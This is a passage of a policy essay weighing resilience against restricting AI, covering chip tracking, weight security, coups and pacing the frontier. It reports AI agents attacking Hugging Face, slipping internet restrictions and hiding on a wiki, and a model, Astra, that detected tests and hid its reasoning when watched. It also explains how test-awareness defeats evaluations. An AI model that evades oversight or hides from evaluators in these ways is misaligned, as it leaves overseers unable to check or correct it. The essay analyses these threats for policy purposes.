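The result depends heavily on the disputed 5%. The next table replaces that figure with estimates from the 2022 tournament. Those forecasts were about human extinction, so the table shows only how much the disagreement affects the result.

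| Chance that the danger is real | Source of the estimate | Waiting beats acting now if *q* is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Median forecasting specialist | Any value |
| 3% | Median AI expert | Above 0.34 |
| 5% | Invented example | Above 0.61 |
| 12% | AI expert at the upper quartile | Above 0.85 |

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably say that this is their point, since the right policy changes with a number nobody can justify. The size of the loss from the disaster matters just as much. If it were 10,000 instead of 1,000, acting now would be better even at the lowest estimate in the table, unless *q* was above about 0.47. They would object that a large enough loss can make any precaution look worthwhile, however unlikely the danger, and they compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

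They would also question the cost of prevention. If restricting AI made other dangers worse and the extra harm came to 30, acting now would cost 50 in total, and waiting would be better whenever research had any chance of success. They prefer measures that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible. If a measure that costs 20 also brings 15 of unrelated benefits, as better hospital security might, its net cost is only 5, and the government should act at once unless *q* is above about 0.90. The example therefore supports much of their programme, provided the measure would prevent the disaster, which is disputed in the case of a takeover.

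The government could also wait for the research but take the precaution anyway if there was still no answer when the danger was close, which would be better than simply acting or waiting. With *q* at 0.5, this would cost 10.5 on average, about half as much as acting immediately. It would cost less than acting immediately whenever *q* was above zero.

This option can work only if people recognise that the danger is close and the precaution works at short notice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels for loss of control, which could help. At level 0, nobody has seen signs of it. At level 1, signs appear only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The July attack on Hugging Face went beyond level 1, because it began in a test but reached a real company.

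The government would also have to act without proof. This is the option's most direct conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because a restriction at that point would still rest on a belief that reasonable people could reject.

### Will the answer come in time?

Nobody can measure *q* for AI as a whole, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of what raises or lowers it.

Tests before release are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise more often when they are being tested, and that they exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous capability could therefore go undetected until after release. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks. If it can't distinguish tests from real tasks, 500 tests have a 99% chance of catching the misbehaviour. If it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, only 50 tests can reveal the misbehaviour,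 and the chance falls to about 40%. If it recognises 99%, the chance is about 5%, so the developer would usually get the same clean result as from a safe model.

Tests can also become too easy. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. In its May 2026 update, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". A government with a warning threshold of 40 hours couldn't have determined from that result whether the model was safely below the threshold or already past it. METR can write longer tasks, but timing a skilled person on one 100-hour task takes two and a half working weeks.

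Careful trials with people are even slower. By the time Hong and colleagues published their biology trial with novices, developers had already released more capable models.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples also show that a test can mislead. The medical software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which in real use would come too late to be helpful. Surprises like this are part of their case for resilience, which is sensible for harms society can survive, but for irreversible harms they are a reason to expect a low *q*.

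Some warnings have come early enough. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. By acting without proof of danger, the companies were already following something like the wait-then-act option. Before any general release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered how well the model could hack and gave it to defenders first.

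These successes all concern what a model can do for a person who misuses it. A model's intentions are harder to test, since a model that plans to misbehave has a reason to hide it. If Kapoor and Narayanan's continuity hypothesis is right, *q* could be quite high even for misalignment, but would be lower for agents that are good at hiding what they have done.

A warning also has to persuade someone to act. In their October essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a 2019 report from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank. The report warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost only one or two dollars per person a year in most countries. Governments had received many similar recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic and never carried out most of them.

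In the invented example, *q* should therefore include the chance that the government acts on the answer. If researchers have a 90% chance of finding it in time and the government has a 60% chance of acting on it, *q* is only 0.54, and waiting is worse than acting now. Governments could raise *q* by deciding in advance which test results would trigger which measures, so that officials don't have to start that debate after the warning arrives.

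## Would restricting access cover what resilience leaves open?

Resilience can't undo a takeover, and it could leave people badly exposed to an engineered disease that resisted vaccines. A restriction on powerful AI would do better only if it stopped the particular danger that resilience misses and its side effects were smaller than the harm it prevented.

### Chips, weights and safeguards

A terrorist group could get a dangerous model by training one, by copying someone else's, or by using one through the company that runs it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a barrier against each route. They want governments to treat AI that could help make weapons of mass destruction much as they treat enriched uranium and dangerous pathogens.

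To stop terrorists from training a model, governments would track high-end AI chips, a policy Hendrycks and his co-authors call compute security. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power that goes into a model and its performance, and inspectors can count chips, unlike ideas. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Manufacturers could also update the chips' built-in software so that each chip estimated its location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country. The estimate is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, but that is usually enough to identify the country.

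AI companies would protect their models' weights from being copied (information security). The paper proposes protecting them only against well-resourced terrorists and employees who might publish the weights on principle. Keeping out a superpower's spies could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, on whom American companies depend. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry more about publication than about spies, and suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

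The remaining barrier is AI security, meaning safeguards on models that people use through the developer. Companies would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities, so that a verified virologist could get help that an anonymous user could not. Some protected systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. Governments would test these safeguards. But Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that developers should need a licence, because good practice changes every year and few agencies could keep up. They would instead presume a developer partly liable if someone used its model to cause mass harm.

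This is a strong case because it is fairly modest. It doesn't rely on any one barrier being perfect, and it doesn't call for restricting most people's use of AI.

### The case against

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people would keep getting around the restrictions and that governments would respond by making them harsher. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that many organisations publish their complete code, data and training methods, and that a state or a rich company can easily afford to train a leading model. Inspectors could watch a few huge data centres, but once training costs had fallen, they could not watch every small one able to train a capable model.

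Narayanan and Kapoor return to the nuclear comparison in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Limiting nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though the weapons depend on a scarce material. Governments had to build that system only once, but they would have to keep tightening restrictions on AI, and the next technology with both peaceful and harmful uses would bring similar demands. They ask supporters of restriction whether they would stop at banning open-weight models, requiring approval for every release, or limiting where AI researchers may move. If supporters can't say, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the demands to keep growing.

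They also compare relying on restriction to relying on a dam, which a single breakthrough in cheaper training could break.

*Superintelligence Strategy* answers some of this. It specifies where it would draw a line on open-weight models, and it rejects both licensing and a purge of foreign researchers. It also uses several barriers, so the failure of one wouldn't necessarily ruin the plan. Chip tracking is harder to defend as a permanent measure against terrorists, because of the falling costs that Toner describes in her essay on adaptation buffers, which she wrote partly in reply to the paper.

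The dam comparison is a good argument against a government relying on restriction alone. It is a weaker argument against restricting a model while strengthening defences, as Anthropic did on a small scale when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to defenders.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best historical example is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software for fear that criminals would use it to hide from the police. It also proposed guaranteed government access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

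The example is a good argument against restricting tools that defenders need, including AI that finds software flaws. It is a weaker argument against restricting a model's ability to design pathogens, which few people need and which could contribute to a disaster that no court ruling would reverse. Another of their examples supports narrow restrictions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised putting any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

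### When is an intervention extraordinary?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their 2026 essay in reply to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Thompson agrees with their original essay that an arms race between attack and defence is normal for a new technology. Locks and lockpicks, or computer viruses and antivirus software, eventually reach a new balance without destroying the world. But he asks what would happen if AI began to improve itself, which no earlier technology has done.

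According to the reply, Thompson concludes that AI is abnormal because it can gain dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect. He thinks governments may therefore need "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that he doesn't specify these regulations and that they had to infer what enforcement would require. Their reply is therefore more effective against a strict, permanent regime than against other regulations Thompson might support.

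Narayanan and Kapoor judge such regulations by the three criteria of their spectrum of extraordinary interventions. They also want more justification if a less restrictive measure would deal with the danger. The table turns the three criteria into questions and gives this reference's own answers for five proposals.

| Proposal | Rests on anticipated harm? | Burdens people not responsible? | Bypasses normal government? |
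|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after someone misuses a model | No | Partly | No |
| Chip export controls | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| A law against publishing virologist-level weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| A legal waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Yes | Mostly not | No |
| An emergency order to stop a training run | Yes | Depends on the danger | Yes |

The test is a guide to how much justification a measure needs, so counting how many criteria the measure meets isn't enough. Narayanan and Kapoor call chip export controls modest because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods, even though the controls arguably meet two of their criteria.

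Responsibility differs between misuse and misalignment. If a terrorist misuses a model, a restriction on the developer burdens a company that didn't choose the attack. If the developer's own agents break into another company, the restriction burdens the organisation that built and ran them. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, controls on a leading laboratory are therefore easier to justify against a loss of control than against terrorism. This is consistent with their September 2026 essay, where they write that standards for how AI companies govern themselves should be "a key way to pace the frontier".

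### What a few months achieve against biological misuse

A short delay removes a much larger share of the added risk if someone is building a defence. Suppose wide access to a capability adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of an engineered epidemic. Access becomes wide six months after the capability first appears, and a defence that removes the added risk is ready 12 months later. People are exposed for that year, which adds about one percentage point to the total risk. If a restriction delays wide access by another six months, but the defence is still ready on the same date, the added risk falls to half a point. But if nobody builds the defence, the same delay lowers the added risk over ten years only from about 9.5 points to 9.

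Even a delay of months may be hard to achieve. Some of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so an American law against publishing dangerous weights wouldn't cover them unless China agreed to something similar. Hendrycks and colleagues think it might, because no government gains when terrorists get a biological weapon, and self-interest has already led the United States to work with its Soviet and Chinese rivals on controlling weapons of mass destruction.

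The proposed ban on publishing virologist-level models also comes late. OpenAI's closed o3 model had matched expert virologists on a written test by April 2025. If open-weight models were four to eight months behind, they reached that level by about the end of the year. A ban would now have to cover more dangerous models, such as those that help trained biologists design a new pathogen. A written test is probably a poor way to set the limit anyway, because a model that scores well may not be able to help someone do the laboratory work.

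Narrow limits on what a model will do for anonymous users seem more practical. They would inconvenience most people very little, and legitimate researchers could apply for access. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to some versions as nonproliferation. They also argue that biological terrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because the information is already online and the same controls on materials work whichever source someone uses. That is a good reason to control materials first, but it doesn't show that filters are useless, because a model can provide advice on a specific failed experiment that a web page can't. Filters are least effective on published models, because users can remove them.

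For biology, then, restriction can reduce the number of attackers for a while, but it can't replace respirators, clean air and vaccines.

### Takeover may begin inside the laboratory

Most nonproliferation measures are poorly suited to preventing an AI takeover. They limit how many people can get a powerful model, but the first model capable of a takeover might still be available only inside the company that trained it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule about who could use them after release would not have prevented the attack.

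A popular compromise, letting companies keep developing AI but slowing its release, has the same problem. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion article, recommends this and compares AI with medicines, which laboratories can develop freely but must test before pharmacies sell them. But OpenAI's agents left the laboratory by themselves, which an experimental drug can't do. Slower release would help against misuse, but controls against a takeover have to begin earlier, when a company trains a model and first uses it internally.

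One nonproliferation measure does help. Locks that stop a thief from copying a model's weights may also stop the model from copying itself out.

Limits on frontier training are more relevant, and only a few organisations would have to obey them. Toner is more hopeful about Hendrycks' chip measures for this purpose. She thinks chips that report how people use them could, with a lot more technical work, help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI. She also suspects that some people who call for permanent nonproliferation to stop terrorists are more worried about takeover and want only a short delay. In her view they would be more credible if they said so, because a permanent ban and a short delay are very different policies.

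A frontier limit doesn't last forever either. If the dangerous level stays the same while training gets cheaper, more organisations will eventually reach it. The limit gives researchers time to make systems at that level safe, so its value depends on whether they succeed.

The few organisations that matter also include rivals who don't trust each other. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect voluntary pauses to work and instead propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each superpower would be ready to sabotage a rival's project if it seemed close to achieving dominance or escaping control, first with hidden cyberattacks and in the worst case by striking data centres. This could delay superintelligence without a treaty. But a government could start a war if it mistook an accident for sabotage, or an ordinary data centre for a dangerous project. Hendrycks and his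 co-authors therefore recommend agreeing in advance on what each kind of attack would mean, and building data centres far from cities.

### Restriction can concentrate power

A small group could also seize power using AI that works exactly as intended. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought point out that people who want to take over a country have always needed help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI could do their work, a leader would no longer need their consent.

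Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI workers that obey one leader, about hidden loyalties that a developer builds into systems the army later adopts, and about a few people having sole access to AI that is very good at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. A coup that succeeded this way might be permanent, because the people in charge would control the courts, the police and the means of resisting. It would fail the tests for resilience for the same reason a takeover by misaligned AI does, which is that nobody who wanted to reverse it could.

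Restricting access to powerful AI can make it more likely that only one actor has it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that defending against a superintelligence would mean concentrating power over AI, but they are more worried about what people will do with it. They already see a worrying example of state control in the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. A rule that left only two or three companies with powerful models would also give their chief executives enormous influence.

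Open release is only a partial remedy. Open-weight models are months behind those of the best laboratories, and computing power matters as much as the model. With the same model, an organisation with a million chips could run about a thousand times as many copies as one with a thousand chips. A dictator who controlled most of a country's chips might not be very worried about an opposition with a good open-weight model.

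Davidson and his co-authors recommend more direct protections: developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup and let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and several independent institutions could share access to the most powerful systems. These measures restrict what the leading organisations may do with AI, whereas nonproliferation mainly restricts which others may join them. A government worried about both takeover and coups should therefore prefer rules that slow the leading organisations or require them to be inspected over rules that only keep others out.

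### What companies and governments tried in 2026

The mildest restriction was limited release, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. It announced that the public version would refuse advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Such limits lose much of their value once open-weight models catch up, so removing them requires no elaborate system.

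Pausing training was more costly. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI stopped its largest training run for a few weeks over the summer to improve security. Safety testers then found that, about half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. In late September, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only once OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition OpenAI judges for itself.

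Competition makes it hard for one company to sustain a pause alone. Rodriguez notes that since 2025 OpenAI's own safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection. Employees described the same pressure in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people at leading AI companies had signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately, because those tools don't yet exist. One signatory warned that a bad version of this could make things worse. The employees did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

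Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was beginning to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could build a lasting network of hijacked computers across the internet. He proposed three steps:

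1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading company, with access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones and take the problem of secret cheating seriously.

He thought that an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

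By the end of November, Anthropic had started working with such evaluators and had delayed the main training of its next model from November to January 2027. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. It used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said no incident had forced the training delay, and Anthropic will extend it if its safeguards are not ready in January.

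Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as a small first step towards a legal limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei wants the law to set the waiting period at 60 to 90 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines six more generations of models between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. At 14 days each, the waits would add 84 days. The proposed legal period would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra time Amodei asked for in September. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because companies could keep using their older models for research while they waited.

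A company that makes such promises can also withdraw them. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the AI industry can't be relied on to restrain itself, and that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors leaves out the severe penalties that back them up. He notes that Anthropic was worried enough to write the essay, but not enough to delay its public share sale in November. Amodei's second essay partly answers him by calling for legislation. The proposed law would let authorities block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and companies should remain liable for harm, but considers Anthropic's own standard of safety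 "woefully inadequate".

The US government has done much less than the employees or Amodei asked for. It set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and the White House accord that several AI companies signed in September supports outside evaluators but is voluntary. President Trump said the dangers Amodei described "won't happen", according to The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up*. China is concerned that American companies are calling for a slowdown to keep it from catching up, Observer reports. Amodei's support for stricter chip controls makes that suspicion harder to dispel, and Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the London institute Chatham House, warns against using the danger as a pretext to entrench American laboratories.

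### Restrictions with an end date

A government could restrict access for a short time and set a deadline for putting the relevant defence in place. Suppose a laboratory discovers that its new model can help trained biologists make a pathogen much more dangerous. A law could delay the release of weights for equally capable models by nine months and require every DNA supplier to adopt better screening within eight. The restriction would end sooner if the suppliers finished before their deadline.

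This would answer some of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections. The law would specify exactly what it restricted and for how long, and the government would have to explain publicly why any defence was late. It would also prevent officials from treating the restriction as a substitute for building the defences.

If the government misses the deadline for putting the defence in place, ending the restriction would leave people exposed, but continuing it could reward the government's delay with a permanent restriction. The better choice depends on the harm. For cyberattacks that society can recover from, the restriction should expire unless the legislature votes to renew it, because defenders lose access to useful tools while it lasts. For a pathogen that could kill millions before a vaccine arrived, it would be safer for the restriction to continue until the legislature voted to end it.

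A date makes less sense for takeover, since nobody knows how long it will take to make a very capable model safe. Amodei suggests checkpoints instead. Under his proposal, described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a company whose model reached a certain level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it. The delay would then last as long as the safety work takes, but someone has to judge the evidence. The checkpoint would be worth very little if the developer's commercial partners were the judges.

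### What would trigger a change of course?

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes, but their 2025 advice sets no threshold for doing so. Their continuity hypothesis suggests one. They should have less confidence in the hypothesis if an agent caused serious harm before anyone had seen a milder case, or if one hid successfully from a company that was looking for it. The agents that used an abandoned wiki for months before outsiders exposed them come close to the second case, although it isn't clear how hard OpenAI was looking for them.

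A government could also track how much AI speeds up AI development. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If AI made progress four times as fast, a year of safety research would have to deal with four years of progress at the unaided pace. A legislature could decide now that stricter rules would apply once the speedup reached a certain level, though companies would then have a reason to dispute the measurement.

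Whoever chooses the threshold shouldn't be able to move it alone. An opinion article in The Business Times, *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, says nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them under competitive pressure. An independent body could hold the threshold instead, with a public vote required to change it.

The most difficult trigger for restricting access is an inconclusive test. Narayanan and Kapoor would be reluctant to restrict a company just because nobody can prove its model safe, since no technology could meet that standard. But evaluators can distinguish a model that passes well-designed tests from one that recognises the tests and hides its reasoning. A legislature could require a company to hold back a model of the second kind until evaluators had a test that worked on it.
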